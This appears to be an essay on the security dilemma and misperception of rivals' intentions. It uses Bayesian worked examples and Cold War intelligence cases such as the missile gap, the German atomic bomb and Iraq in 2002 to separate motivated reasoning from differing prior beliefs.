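In a security dilemma, a state's attempts to make itself safer often make its neighbours less safe, and they arm in response. The colonel thinks of missile defence as a shield. The rival's generals may fear that a country with missile defence could strike first and then shoot down the few missiles its rival had left, so they may build more. The colonel then takes the new missiles as evidence of hostility, although his own programme helped prompt the build-up.

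In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether offensive weapons look different from defensive ones. If defence is easier and the weapons look different, a peaceful state can buy only defensive weapons, and its neighbours can see that it has. If attack is easier and the weapons look the same, a peaceful state has to arm much as an aggressor would, so its neighbours can learn very little about its aims from what it buys.

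During the Cold War, deterrence theorists worried that the Soviet Union would respond to any concession by demanding more, while spiral theorists worried that threats would frighten it into arming further. Jervis compared the two camps in *Hypotheses on Misperception*. He thought they disagreed because they perceived Soviet intentions differently, not because their values, methods or general views of international politics differed. He complained that the spiral theorists offered little or no evidence for their assumption that the Soviet Union was basically content with what it had.

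He also argued that decision-makers fit new information into the theories and images they already hold, which largely determine what they notice. This is closer to confirmation bias than to motivated reasoning, and some of it is unavoidable, since nobody can interpret a troop movement without some idea of what troops are for. But it means an early mistake about a rival's aims can last a long time. James Richter's *Perpetuating the Cold War* describes two governments that each saw the other as aggressive and feared looking weak. If that fear stops both from making the first concession, neither gets the evidence that might change its mind.

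Not every conflict is a misunderstanding. Even in retrospect, it is hard to see what the Western powers could have offered Japan before 1941 to make it feel secure.

### Dulles and the Soviet concessions

John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, is the best-known example of a person with a view of a rival that no evidence seemed to change. Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, analysed Dulles's public statements about the Soviet Union. When Dulles thought Soviet policy had become less hostile, he attributed the change to Soviet weakness or failure, and his opinion of the Soviet system did not improve. For example, when the Soviet government announced in 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles remarked that he would rather have those men standing guard than making atomic bombs.

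If hostile acts show that a state is hostile, and friendly acts show that it is hostile but weak, then no act can show that it is friendly. But a person could reach nearly the same position by following Bayes's rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official gives a 5 per cent chance that the Soviet Union is peaceful, a 30 per cent chance that it is hostile but weak, and a 65 per cent chance that it is hostile and strong. He thinks a peaceful state would make a certain concession 60 per cent of the time. So would a weak hostile state, which needs a rest, but a strong hostile one would do so only 5 per cent of the time. The Soviet Union makes the concession. Multiplying each starting figure by the matching chance, and rescaling so that they add up to 100, gives:

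| | Before | After one concession | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | 5% | 12% | 14% |
| Hostile but weak | 30% | 74% | 85% |
| Hostile and strong | 65% | 13% | 1% |

The official concludes that the Soviet Union is weak, much as Dulles did, and his arithmetic is correct. He started out thinking that a weak hostile state was six times as likely as a peaceful one, and he expects both to make concessions of this kind equally often. More concessions therefore cannot change that ratio or raise his probability for "peaceful" above about 14 per cent. To change his mind, he would need to see something that a peaceful state would do and a weak hostile one would not.

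A prior belief could therefore explain most of what Holsti found. It would not explain a complete refusal to change one's mind, since even this official more than doubles his estimate of the probability that the Soviet Union is peaceful. Public statements are also imperfect evidence of private belief. Dulles had to persuade Congress to pay for armies and persuade allies to stay together, so he might have kept any doubts about the Soviet threat to himself.

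Ullrich concludes in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation* that Dulles and President Eisenhower did change their perceptions of the Soviet Union and its ideology, but not until 1956, despite the years of change after Stalin's death in 1953. Dulles was therefore very slow to update. It is harder to judge whether he was too slow, because Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956.

### Experiments on friendly and hostile acts

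A costly signal is an act that shows a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would lose too much by doing it. A state loses little by giving a speech about peace, whatever its intentions, so the speech's likelihood ratio is close to 1. The ratio might be much higher if the rival destroyed half its launchers. If 30 per cent of peaceful states in its position would do this but only 5 per cent of hostile ones, the ratio would be 6 in favour of peaceful intentions.

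Iran made concessions of this kind in the 2015 nuclear agreement. It agreed to give up about 98 per cent of its enriched uranium and remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich it, in return for sanctions relief. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, used the agreement in two survey experiments with members of the American public. The experiments suggested that the effect of a costly signal depends heavily on who receives it, whereas standard theories treat the cost as a property of the signal itself. The people most likely to change their beliefs were those who needed reassurance least, so the signals widened disagreement among Americans.

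Kertzer and his co-authors see this as motivated scepticism, like that of Taber and Lodge's students, but different priors could produce some of it. Suppose one American gives a 40 per cent chance that Iran will keep its word and another gives 5 per cent, and both think the concessions have a likelihood ratio of 3. The first person's estimate rises 27 points to 67 per cent, and the second's rises 9 points to 14 per cent. The gap between them grows from 35 points to 53, even though both have multiplied their odds by the same number. To show that the sceptic was protecting a belief, a researcher would need to know that the sceptic had multiplied the odds by a smaller number, and that honest doubt about Iran's reasons for signing could not explain the difference.

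*Quick on the Draw* (Kim, 2022) compared friendly and hostile acts in a survey experiment with a representative sample of the American public. Some participants read about a state that mobilised part of its army, and others about a state that withdrew part of it. Participants saw mobilising even a small proportion as aggressive, but withdrawing even a large proportion did not persuade them that the state was being conciliatory. Kim calls this a negativity bias.

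A hostile prior alone would not necessarily make people respond this way. Someone who already thinks a state is 80 per cent likely to be hostile has little room to become more certain. If a mobilisation were three times as likely from a hostile state as from a peaceful one, and a withdrawal three times as likely from a peaceful state as from a hostile one, the mobilisation would raise her estimate by 12 points, to 92 per cent, and the withdrawal would lower it by 23, to 57. She should therefore respond more to the withdrawal. But participants may have been judging whether the act was sincere, and people who think a state is hostile will sensibly doubt its withdrawals more than its mobilisations. The two acts may also differ in strength as evidence, because troops who leave a border can return in a week, while a peaceful state has few reasons to mobilise. Kim's result shows that Americans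 treat the two acts differently, but showing that they are wrong to do so would require a record of what states did after withdrawing.

Many people believe that hawks, who favour force or pressure against a rival, are better at making peace than doves, who favour compromise. They often give the example of Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist who visited China in 1972. Voters do respond better to reconciliation when their own leader has a hawkish reputation. But Mattes and Weeks (2022) argue in *Reacting to the Olive Branch* that the rival must also respond, and that hawks who make conciliatory gestures may be at a disadvantage abroad.

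History is a poor guide here. If peacemaking is riskier at home for doves, they may offer it only when they expect a warm reply, which would make them look more successful than they are. Experiments avoid this problem by varying the leader's reputation while keeping the gesture the same. They also test how people use priors, since a reputation is a reason to expect certain behaviour. Suppose the colonel gives a dovish foreign leader a 50 per cent chance of sincerely wanting peace and a hawkish one 20 per cent. The hawk's offer surprises the colonel more, so he gives it a likelihood ratio of 3, compared with 1.5 for the dove's. His estimate rises to 60 per cent for the dove and 43 per cent for the hawk. The hawk's offer has changed his mind more, but he still trusts the dove more, and he can reach that conclusion without motivated reasoning.

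Richard Herrmann's *How Attachments to the Nation Shape Beliefs About the World* (2017) traces motivated reasoning to people's feelings for their country. People strongly attached to a nation have a motive to believe that it is good and that its opponents are not. The economist Kenneth Boulding, whom Holsti quotes, complained in 1959 that people divide nations into good and bad and imagine that their own has "spotless virtue".

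Like party loyalty, attachment to a country is hard to separate from prior beliefs. A patriotic American may have read different history books from a less patriotic one, served in the army, or spent more time with people who served. A researcher can describe the same military base as American to some people and Russian to others, but an American who judges the two differently may do so because she knows more about what her own government is likely to do with a base. A more convincing experiment would assign people a side to argue, as Little and Nunnari did.

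### Whether officials respond like the public

Most of these experiments tested ordinary people, who spent a few minutes on questions that officials may study for a whole career. This matters less for Mattes and Weeks, because leaders consider what voters will accept before they make or answer an offer, and so public opinion is part of what Mattes and Weeks want to explain. It matters more for the Iranian and military signals, because the people who most need to interpret those are usually ministers or intelligence analysts. In 2022 Kertzer pooled experiments that researchers had run on both political elites and the public, and found that the two groups mostly responded in similar ways. That is a good reason to take the survey results seriously, though a specialist on Iran could still respond differently from a voter even if the two groups respond similarly on average.

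Officials also differ in what evidence they look at. Yarhi-Milo argues that threat assessments depend on which indicators observers use to predict an adversary's intentions, and that scholars had seldom studied which ones observers choose. She compared British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s with American views of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Political leaders tended to rely on their own theories and on vivid personal impressions, such as those from Reagan's meetings with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Intelligence agencies relied more on military capabilities, which they were better equipped to count.

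Two honest officials may also disagree because they rely on different evidence. One may infer from a summit meeting that a rival's intentions have changed, while the other notes that the rival has as many tanks as before and concludes that they have not. An agency that counts weapons has an interest in treating them as the best evidence of intentions, but it may rely on them just because it knows how to measure them. Jervis warned that psychological findings should be applied to organisations only with great care. That caution applies here because an official report may pass through dozens of people with different habits and interests.

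### Threats that leaders would rather not see

Leaders can also fail to see a real threat because the consequences of facing it would be too hard to accept. Jervis, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein made this argument in *Psychology and Deterrence* (1985). Standard deterrence theory assumes that clear warnings backed by enough force will be believed. But in several of their cases, leaders under strong pressure at home persuaded themselves that the other side would not carry out its threat, or not yet.

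Lebow's account of the Falkland Islands, which Britain governed and Argentina claimed, shows motivated reasoning on both sides. In 1980 British members of Parliament attacked a proposal to give Argentina sovereignty over the islands and lease them back. The government was also unwilling to pay for a garrison large enough to defend them, and in 1981 it decided to save money by withdrawing HMS *Endurance*, the navy's patrol ship in the area. It could neither give the islands up nor protect them cheaply, so it had strong reason to hope that Argentina would keep negotiating. Argentina invaded in April 1982. Its military government badly needed a success at home and had convinced itself that Britain would not fight to get the islands back, but Britain did.

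A different prior could explain much of the British mistake. Argentina had pressed its claim for many years without invading, so an analyst who predicted another year of negotiation would have been right every time until 1982. An official inquiry under Lord Franks concluded in 1983 that the government could not have foreseen the invasion when it came. Lebow's explanation is still plausible, but the convenience of the government's belief does not prove that the government held it for that reason.

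The same problem arises with the war of October 1973, when Egypt and Syria surprised Israel. Israeli intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft that could strike Israeli airfields. Analysts could believe this without wanting it to be true. But Israel had mobilised some of its forces that spring, at considerable expense, and no attack had come. The false alarm was a fair reason to trust the theory more, but it also made another mobilisation unattractive.

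Both errors can occur in the same war. Before the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, it repeatedly signalled its intentions, but Saddam Hussein discounted the signals. American officials expected Iraqis to greet their troops as liberators, which helps explain why they planned so badly for the aftermath.

Rigoli's model, in which a person adopts the belief with the best expected consequences, can show how a high price leads to neglect. Take an official who unconsciously puts the chance of an attack at 60 per cent. Correctly dismissing the threat is worth 10 to her. Correctly believing in it is worth only 4, because she then has to raise taxes to pay for a fleet. Both kinds of mistake are worth 0. The values are:

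believing in the threat: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4

dismissing it: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.0

She will dismiss the threat until her unconscious estimate of its probability passes 71 per cent. If the threat were easy to counter, so that correctly believing in it was worth 9, she would start to believe in it at about 53 per cent.

This suggests a way to look for the motive. A sensible government will spend less on a threat that is expensive to counter, so differences in how it responds are weak evidence of motivated reasoning. But the price of a fleet has no bearing on whether an enemy will attack. If officials give lower probabilities to threats that are expensive to counter than to cheap ones backed by equally strong evidence, the price is probably influencing their beliefs. It is hard to find two threats with equally strong evidence, and to get officials to write the probabilities down.

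It is also hard to say whether leaders more often neglect threats or exaggerate them. When they miss a threat, the result is often an invasion on a known date, followed by an inquiry. When they exaggerate a threat and prepare for an attack that never comes, their supporters can say that the preparations prevented it.

### Do known biases favour hawks?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued in a 2007 magazine article, and at greater length in the 2009 chapter "Hawkish Biases", that the errors psychologists have found in human judgement mostly favour hawks. These errors, they argued, make people more suspicious and hostile, and less willing to trust or compromise, than the facts justify.

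Overconfidence was one of Kahneman and Renshon's main examples. Econlib (2015) quotes their account of a war game that other researchers ran with people from around Cambridge, Massachusetts. Players first ranked themselves against the others. In each of six rounds, they could then negotiate, surrender, threaten or fight, among other options. The more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War* reports that Renshon traces such overconfidence to three kinds of optimism: people exaggerate their own strengths, overestimate their control over events and expect unrealistically good outcomes. He and Kahneman called the prediction that the Iraq war would be a "cakewalk" the latest in a long series of bad predictions by hawks.

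They also suggest that a leader who is losing a war may keep fighting because people tend to gamble to avoid a certain loss. Most people who must choose between losing $890 for certain and a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000 choose the gamble, although its expected loss is larger, at $900. Another of their examples is reactive devaluation, which means valuing an offer less because an opponent made it. In one experiment, Israeli Jews thought less of an Israeli peace proposal when researchers told them that Palestinians had written it.

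The war game shows a link between confidence and attacking, but players who liked to fight may also have been the kind who rated themselves highly. Optimism can also lead to dovish views. An official who overestimates her control over events may believe that one good summit will end a rivalry, and the British government's hopes for the Falklands were optimistic without being hawkish. Jervis, Lebow and Stein describe several leaders whose wishful thinking made them less alarmed than they should have been. A list of hawkish biases can therefore be accurate and still mislead readers about the overall effect of bias, if it omits biases that favour compromise, delay or inaction.

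A bias towards suspicion does not mean that suspicion is mistaken in a particular case. Kahneman and Renshon accepted this, and pointed out that British hawks were right about Germany before the Second World War. They claimed that hawks win more arguments than they should, but testing this would require knowing how many they should have won.

Another objection was that governments decide in groups, where colleagues might correct each other. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested this in three large experiments. They studied reactive devaluation, the tendency to take risks to avoid losses, and the intentionality bias, which leads people to assume that someone did harm on purpose. Groups were about as biased as individuals, whether or not a leader made the final decision, and more diverse groups did no better. This weakens the objection,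 though groups recruited for an experiment lack the expertise and shared history of a real cabinet, and their members won't lose office over a mistake.

Different prior beliefs could explain some of these biases better than others. An opponent's proposal probably favors the opponent, so it can be reasonable to value it less after learning who wrote it. People who assume that harm is deliberate may have experienced a lot of deliberate harm. Risk-taking to avoid losses is harder to explain this way. In the classic experiments, researchers describe the same outcomes as gains to some people and as losses to others, and the two groups choose differently. That is good evidence of a bias, but the bias affects people's choices and need not involve a false belief about the rival.

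Warning people about a bias sometimes helps. Harvard Magazine describes a negotiation exercise at Harvard Business School in which people who had learned about overconfidence showed less of it and did much better than those who had not. But it adds that such efforts have worked only intermittently.

### What to write down before the next move

An observer who interprets a rival's actions only after seeing them can nearly always make them fit what she already thinks. She can make this harder by writing down beforehand what she believes and what she would conclude from each possible move. She should list a weak hostile state and a strong hostile state as separate possibilities. Otherwise, when the rival makes concessions, she may not notice that she has changed her mind only about its strength and not about its hostility.

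Suppose the colonel gives a 10 per cent chance that the rival is peaceful, 30 per cent that it is hostile but weak and 60 per cent that it is hostile and strong. The campaigner's figures are 50, 25 and 25. They agree on how likely each kind of state is to make each of four moves in the next year. The last two columns of the table show the chance that the colonel and the campaigner should each give to the rival being peaceful after seeing only one of those moves.

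| Possible move | If peaceful | If hostile but weak | If hostile and strong | Colonel: from 10% to | Campaigner: from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers talks in a speech | 70% | 70% | 60% | 11% | 52% |
| Stops missile tests for six months | 50% | 50% | 10% | 19% | 63% |
| Lets foreign inspectors stay in its missile factory | 20% | 4% | 1% | 53% | 89% |
| Moves launchers towards the border | 5% | 10% | 30% | 2% | 20% |

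The numbers are invented, and real ones would be rough guesses, but writing them down makes both readers commit themselves before they know which move would suit them. The colonel can no longer dismiss the inspectors as a trick without explaining why he thought a hostile state would so rarely admit them. If he can't name any conciliatory act that would raise his estimate that the rival is peaceful above, say, 30 per cent, he holds the kind of belief Holsti attributed to Dulles. The campaigner has to do the same for hostile acts. If she would explain the launchers as a natural response to missile defence, she should put a higher figure in the "peaceful" column now.

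An expert who names an act that would persuade them a rival is peaceful should choose one that a peaceful rival could reasonably perform. Demanding complete disarmament would seem open-minded but ensure that nothing ever counted as evidence, because a peaceful state that feared its neighbours would also refuse. The expert should also describe the act precisely enough that someone else could tell whether it had happened. For inspections, that means stating the number of inspectors, how long they must stay and which buildings they may enter.

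Each reader should also note what they would have to do if they were wrong. The colonel might have to give up a programme, and the campaigner might have to support one. Whichever of them finds this harder to write down should ask a colleague with a different stake to check the figures before the rival acts.

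## Checking estimates of a rival's strength against the record

The number of missiles a rival had usually becomes known eventually, when governments open their files or inspectors get in, though the rival's intentions may stay uncertain. Historians can then compare each agency's estimate with the true figure. A wrong estimate doesn't prove that an agency's interests influenced it. But where several agencies had the same evidence and different things to gain, the pattern of their errors is some evidence of how much those interests mattered.

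### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", meaning that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. In December, according to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the American intelligence agencies jointly forecast 100 Soviet missiles by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961, but the true number in mid-1961 was four.

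By 1960 the agencies disagreed openly and recorded their dissents in National Intelligence Estimates, the joint reports they write for the president. The Air Force ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, and a large Soviet force would justify buying more of both. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money. The CIA and the State Department had no weapons to buy, though either could expect to be blamed if it missed a threat.

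The table gives their figures for Soviet launchers. The August 1960 forecasts come from *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* and from a later CIA memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The June and September 1961 forecasts come from the estimates *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The actual numbers are from a CIA history, Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*.

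| | Mid-1961, forecast in August 1960 | Mid-1961, estimated in June 1961 | Mid-1963, forecast in August 1960 | Mid-1963, forecast in June 1961 | Mid-1963, forecast in September 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | at least 120 | 700 | 550 | about 250 |
| State Department | 150–200 | 75–125 | 400–700 | 200–450 | 75–125 |
| CIA | 150 | 50–100 | 400 | 150–300 | 75–125 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | "a few" | 200 | 100–200 | 75–125 |
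| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 91 | 91 | 91 |

Better evidence arrived between the first column and the last. In August 1960 a satellite from the secret Corona programme returned the first usable film of Soviet territory. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted people to believe in a force that hardly existed. Satellite photographs from June and July showed two launch complexes. In September a panel of outside experts concluded that no more than 25 launchers were working, and the agencies cut their estimate of current strength to between 10 and 25.

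They also worked out why there were so few. The first Soviet missile weighed about 500,000 pounds and used a fuel that crews could not leave in it for long. Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a handful and wait for a better model. With this information, every agency except the Air Force forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The Air Force dissented again and still believed there had been about 50 in mid-1961.

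### Did budgets cause the error?

Parkinson and Potter point out that the August 1960 estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes, which supported the short-term interests of the services. They have a stake too, since they were writing for the CIA, which took part in the quarrel. But the three services' forecasts matched what each could gain in a fight over money. The Air Force's conduct also looks suspicious, because it was slow to share its list of suspected launch sites. The chairman of the joint missile committee, an Air Force colonel, had to demand the evidence from his own service. When a working group went through about 95 possible locations, it could confirm only the known test range.

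The Air Force also disagreed with the CIA, Army and Navy about why the Soviet Union had stopped testing its missile for a long period in 1958 and 1959. Garthoff writes that the other three thought engineers had run into problems, while the Air Force thought the missile worked so well that deployment was already under way. In June 1961 the Air Force conceded that some of its suspected sites might turn out to be mistakes, but added that "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them", which meant that no search could count against its belief.

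But the State Department had no missile programme to promote, and its figures were the second highest throughout. The Army and Navy had reasons to want a high number as well as a low one. The Army was developing a defence against missiles, and the Navy was building submarines whose great advantage was that Soviet missiles could not target them. In February 1960 both services had accepted a forecast of about 140 launchers for mid-1961, the low end of the agencies' common range. By August they had cut this to 50. Their budgets were much the same, but the agencies had searched all their evidence again in the meantime and found no launch sites. Even the lowest August forecast was more than 12 times too high, so something must have misled all the agencies.

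Part of the answer is that the estimators knew very little. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, prepared a briefing note in February 1961 that the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) reproduces. Kent was confident about the missile's range and design because American stations could monitor its test flights. But the evidence on how many missiles the Soviet Union was making and deploying was so poor that he would have preferred to give no numbers, and he gave them only because the threat was so important. *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, an estimate from 1960, shows that the belief in mass production rested on the success of the tests, the more than two years that had passed since they began, and Khrushchev's claim that production was starting.

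Thin data leaves room for large errors, but worst-case planning gives a reason for them all to be in the same direction. Garthoff explains that analysts leaned towards the most dangerous plausible case because they thought an underestimate could bring defeat while an overestimate would only waste money. In June 1961 the State Department argued openly that policymakers needed to know the largest force the Soviet Union could have, which it put at 200 launchers. It kept this figure separate from its estimate of the probable force, but politicians and journalists often did not make that distinction.

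Worst-case planning can't be the whole explanation, though, because the agencies didn't exaggerate everything. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, points out that in the same years they greatly underestimated the shorter-range missiles that the Soviet Union was aiming at Europe. By 1963 that error roughly cancelled out their overestimate of longer-range missiles. Americans had assumed that Soviet planners would give priority to weapons that could hit America.

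American analysts had made a similar mistake about bombers. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) describes how they expected the Soviet Union to copy the United States by building a large fleet of intercontinental bombers, although it had little experience of long-range bombing. In 1955 they forecast nearly 800 Soviet heavy bombers by 1960, but the Soviet Union never had more than about 150, plus 50 tankers. With missiles, they calculated how many the Soviet Union would need to destroy American bomber bases and assumed it would probably aim for about that many. British intelligence had much the same evidence but made lower, more accurate estimates of Soviet intercontinental missiles, which also suggests that assumptions caused much of the American error.

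The agencies also disagreed about how much weight to give searches that found nothing. In August 1960 the Army's intelligence chief complained that the others were setting aside negative evidence and so overestimating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American cameras had covered a fifth of the likely territory and would have recognised any launch complex there. If the Soviet Union had 12 complexes scattered at random, the chance of missing them all was 0.8¹², or about 7 per cent. If it had only one, the chance was 80 per cent, so finding nothing was nearly 12 times as likely with one complex as with 12. The Air Force, however, believed that Soviet secrecy hid most sites. If the cameras would have recognised only a quarter of the complexes they passed over, the chance of finding nothing rises to 54 per cent with 12 complexes and 95 per cent with one, and the ratio between them falls to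 about 1.8.

What each service stood to gain therefore explains some of the differences between their estimates, and perhaps the Air Force's refusal to give way in September 1961, but it explains little of the error that all the agencies shared. Even the Air Force's figures could have come from a prior belief about Soviet aims. Its intelligence chief maintained that the Soviet Union wanted clear military superiority, not just deterrence. An officer who sincerely believed that would have expected many Soviet missiles even if the Air Force had nothing to gain from a high estimate.

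### The German atomic bomb

Fear of a German bomb did much to start the American atomic programme. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists alive, and control of uranium mines in Czechoslovakia. Allied scientists, many of them refugees from Hitler, assumed that the Germans had at least as good a start as they did. They dreaded this conclusion, so wishful thinking can hardly explain it. Missing a real bomb would have been far worse for them than racing against an imaginary one, which is the kind of imbalance that Rigoli's model describes. But the belief was also reasonable, given what they knew.

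The German army had decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the physicists had continued with a modest reactor project. The Alsos mission was an American team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies across Europe. In November 1944, papers that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had left in Strasbourg showed the team how little the Germans had achieved. In April 1945 the team reached the last German reactor, which was in a cave at Haigerloch and had never sustained a chain reaction.

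Work on the American bomb continued. The United States was still fighting Japan and had spent an enormous sum on the programme, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Los Alamos laboratory at the end of 1944 because there was no German bomb to deter. He later recalled that colleagues gave other reasons for staying, including scientific curiosity and the hope of saving American lives in the war with Japan. The belief that Germany was building a bomb had justified starting the programme, but by then few people thought the programme depended on it. When someone defends a policy by pointing to a rival's progress, a useful check is whether they would drop the policy if the rival stopped.

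### Threats that agencies underestimated

On 20 September 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union could have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably by mid-1953. The Soviet Union had already tested one three weeks earlier, on 29 August. American analysts had underestimated how much uranium the Soviets could get, and did not know how much the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to them from Los Alamos. Some Americans were also reluctant to believe that a poorer country could catch up so fast, but the analysts' lack of information is enough to explain the mistake.

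The next error was an overestimate. Garthoff cites an August 1950 memorandum in which the CIA credited the Soviet Union with 25 available bombs, when the Soviets had no stockpile of ready weapons.

The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for much longer. In 1972 the Soviet government signed a treaty banning such weapons, then secretly expanded its work on them, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Western agencies suspected cheating, especially after an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they did not grasp the scale of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

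Matthew Meselson, an American biologist who had urged his government to give up biological weapons, at first found it plausible that contaminated meat had caused the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, as Soviet officials claimed. A critic could say that Meselson had a stake in the treaty's success. Such a stake may lead an arms control campaigner to give a rival too much credit, but it did not stop Meselson from following the evidence once he could collect it. After the Cold War, he led the team that went to Sverdlovsk and showed that the anthrax had leaked from a military site.

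Iraq's nuclear programme also surprised foreign governments. Before the 1991 war, inspectors regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared, and Western agencies knew Iraq was trying to buy equipment for a bomb. After the war, inspectors found a far larger secret effort. Part of it used giant magnets to enrich uranium. Analysts had not been looking for this method, which the United States had abandoned after the Second World War. Experts still disagree about how close Iraq was to a weapon, but it was closer than most of them had thought.

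### Iraq in 2002

That discovery helps explain the opposite mistake in October 2002, when the American agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country, found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. Analysts had missed a hidden Iraqi programme once, so they had good reason not to be reassured when they failed to find another. They also had little new evidence, because inspectors had left Iraq in 1998.

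Some agencies had dissented on particular points. Iraq had tried to buy thousands of aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought they were probably for something else, and they turned out to be for artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was building small drones mainly to spread biological agents. In 1961 the Air Force and the State Department had given the highest figures for Soviet missiles, so neither consistently exaggerated threats.

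In 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee reported that it had found no evidence for the widespread suspicion that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgements about Iraq's weapons, though several of its Democratic members argued that the pressure had been real. In 2005 a presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb also concluded that political pressure had not changed any analytic judgement, but added that analysts had worked in an atmosphere that did not encourage them to doubt what everyone believed. In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review found no deliberate distortion in the intelligence assessments, but criticised the government's published dossier for leaving out warnings about how thin the intelligence was. Butler also thought that analysts had overreacted to earlier underestimates.

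These findings are good evidence that officials did not order analysts to write things they did not believe, but weaker evidence against motivated reasoning. Investigators relied heavily on asking analysts whether anyone had pressured them, which would not have revealed an unconscious motive. The Silberman–Robb commission also had no authority to examine how political leaders had used the intelligence. Analysts could have made the same error without motivated reasoning, because of a strong prior belief based on Iraq's use of chemical weapons in the 1980s and its lies to inspectors in the 1990s. The French and German governments opposed the war, yet their intelligence services also suspected that Iraq still had some banned weapons.

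### Why famous failures can't give an error rate

Famous mistakes don't show how often intelligence agencies are wrong, because they leave out the estimates that were right. Depending on which mistakes a reader picks, they can suggest that governments exaggerate threats (the missile gap, the German bomb, Iraq in 2002) or miss them (the Soviet bomb, Biopreparat, Iraq before 1991). Suppose an agency gets 900 of 1,000 forecasts right. If historians write books about ten of the 100 mistakes and none of the successes, their readers will see only failures. To find the real error rate, someone has to decide which forecasts to count before knowing how they turned out, and then score all of them.

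Wohlstetter took all the long-range predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers in the US defence secretary's annual statements from 1962 onwards that he could check by 1972, and found 51. The middle of the predicted range was above the true number only twice, and the top of the range reached it only nine times. For intercontinental missiles, the middle of the range averaged 67 per cent of the number the Soviet Union eventually had. Many of those missiles already existed or were under construction when the secretary made each prediction. Without those missiles, the growth predicted by the middle of the range was about a third of the actual growth.

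This is strong evidence against the idea that American officials always exaggerated. But the 51 predictions are not independent, because many describe the same build-up a year or two apart. One mistaken belief, that the Soviet Union did not want to match the American force, could have made most of them wrong. The predictions also begin just after the missile gap ended. Wohlstetter had a stake in the result, because he was attacking the theory that exaggerated fears drove the arms race, but anyone can check his count. His work helped to prompt the Team B exercise of 1976, in which outside critics reassessed the CIA's evidence.

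A 1989 CIA review of the agency's own forecasts, included in Haines and Leggett's *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Union, 1947-1991* (2001), found that estimates made between 1974 and 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its intercontinental forces. Official American forecasts were therefore too high in the late 1950s, too low in the 1960s and too high again from the mid-1970s. The armed services wanted money in all three periods, so a constant wish for bigger budgets can't explain why the errors changed direction. Overcorrection fits better, and Wohlstetter himself suggested that embarrassment over the missile gap had encouraged a swing to the opposite extreme.

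Scores on other subjects are more encouraging. A 2014 study by the psychologist David Mandel and the former intelligence analyst Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were good at telling what would happen from what would not. Their main fault was underconfidence, since events they called likely happened more often than their probabilities implied. By contrast, the roughly 2,000 national security officials in Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) were heavily overconfident when they put probabilities on statements about international affairs. The Canadian analysts were writing about their own specialities, and managers reviewed their reports, whereas Friedman's officials answered a survey alone. Neither study measured how accurate agencies are about secret weapons, where the rival is trying to deceive them and the answer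 may take decades to emerge.

### Checking an estimate

These cases suggest several checks that a reader can make without access to secret files. One is to compare estimates from agencies with opposite interests, as with the toxicologists in industry and universities. An American official who saw only the CIA's figure of 150 launchers in August 1960 would not have known that two services thought 50 was more likely, based on the same evidence. But the true number can fall outside the range of the agencies' estimates. For mid-1961, it was far below all of them because the agencies all assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy its first missile widely.

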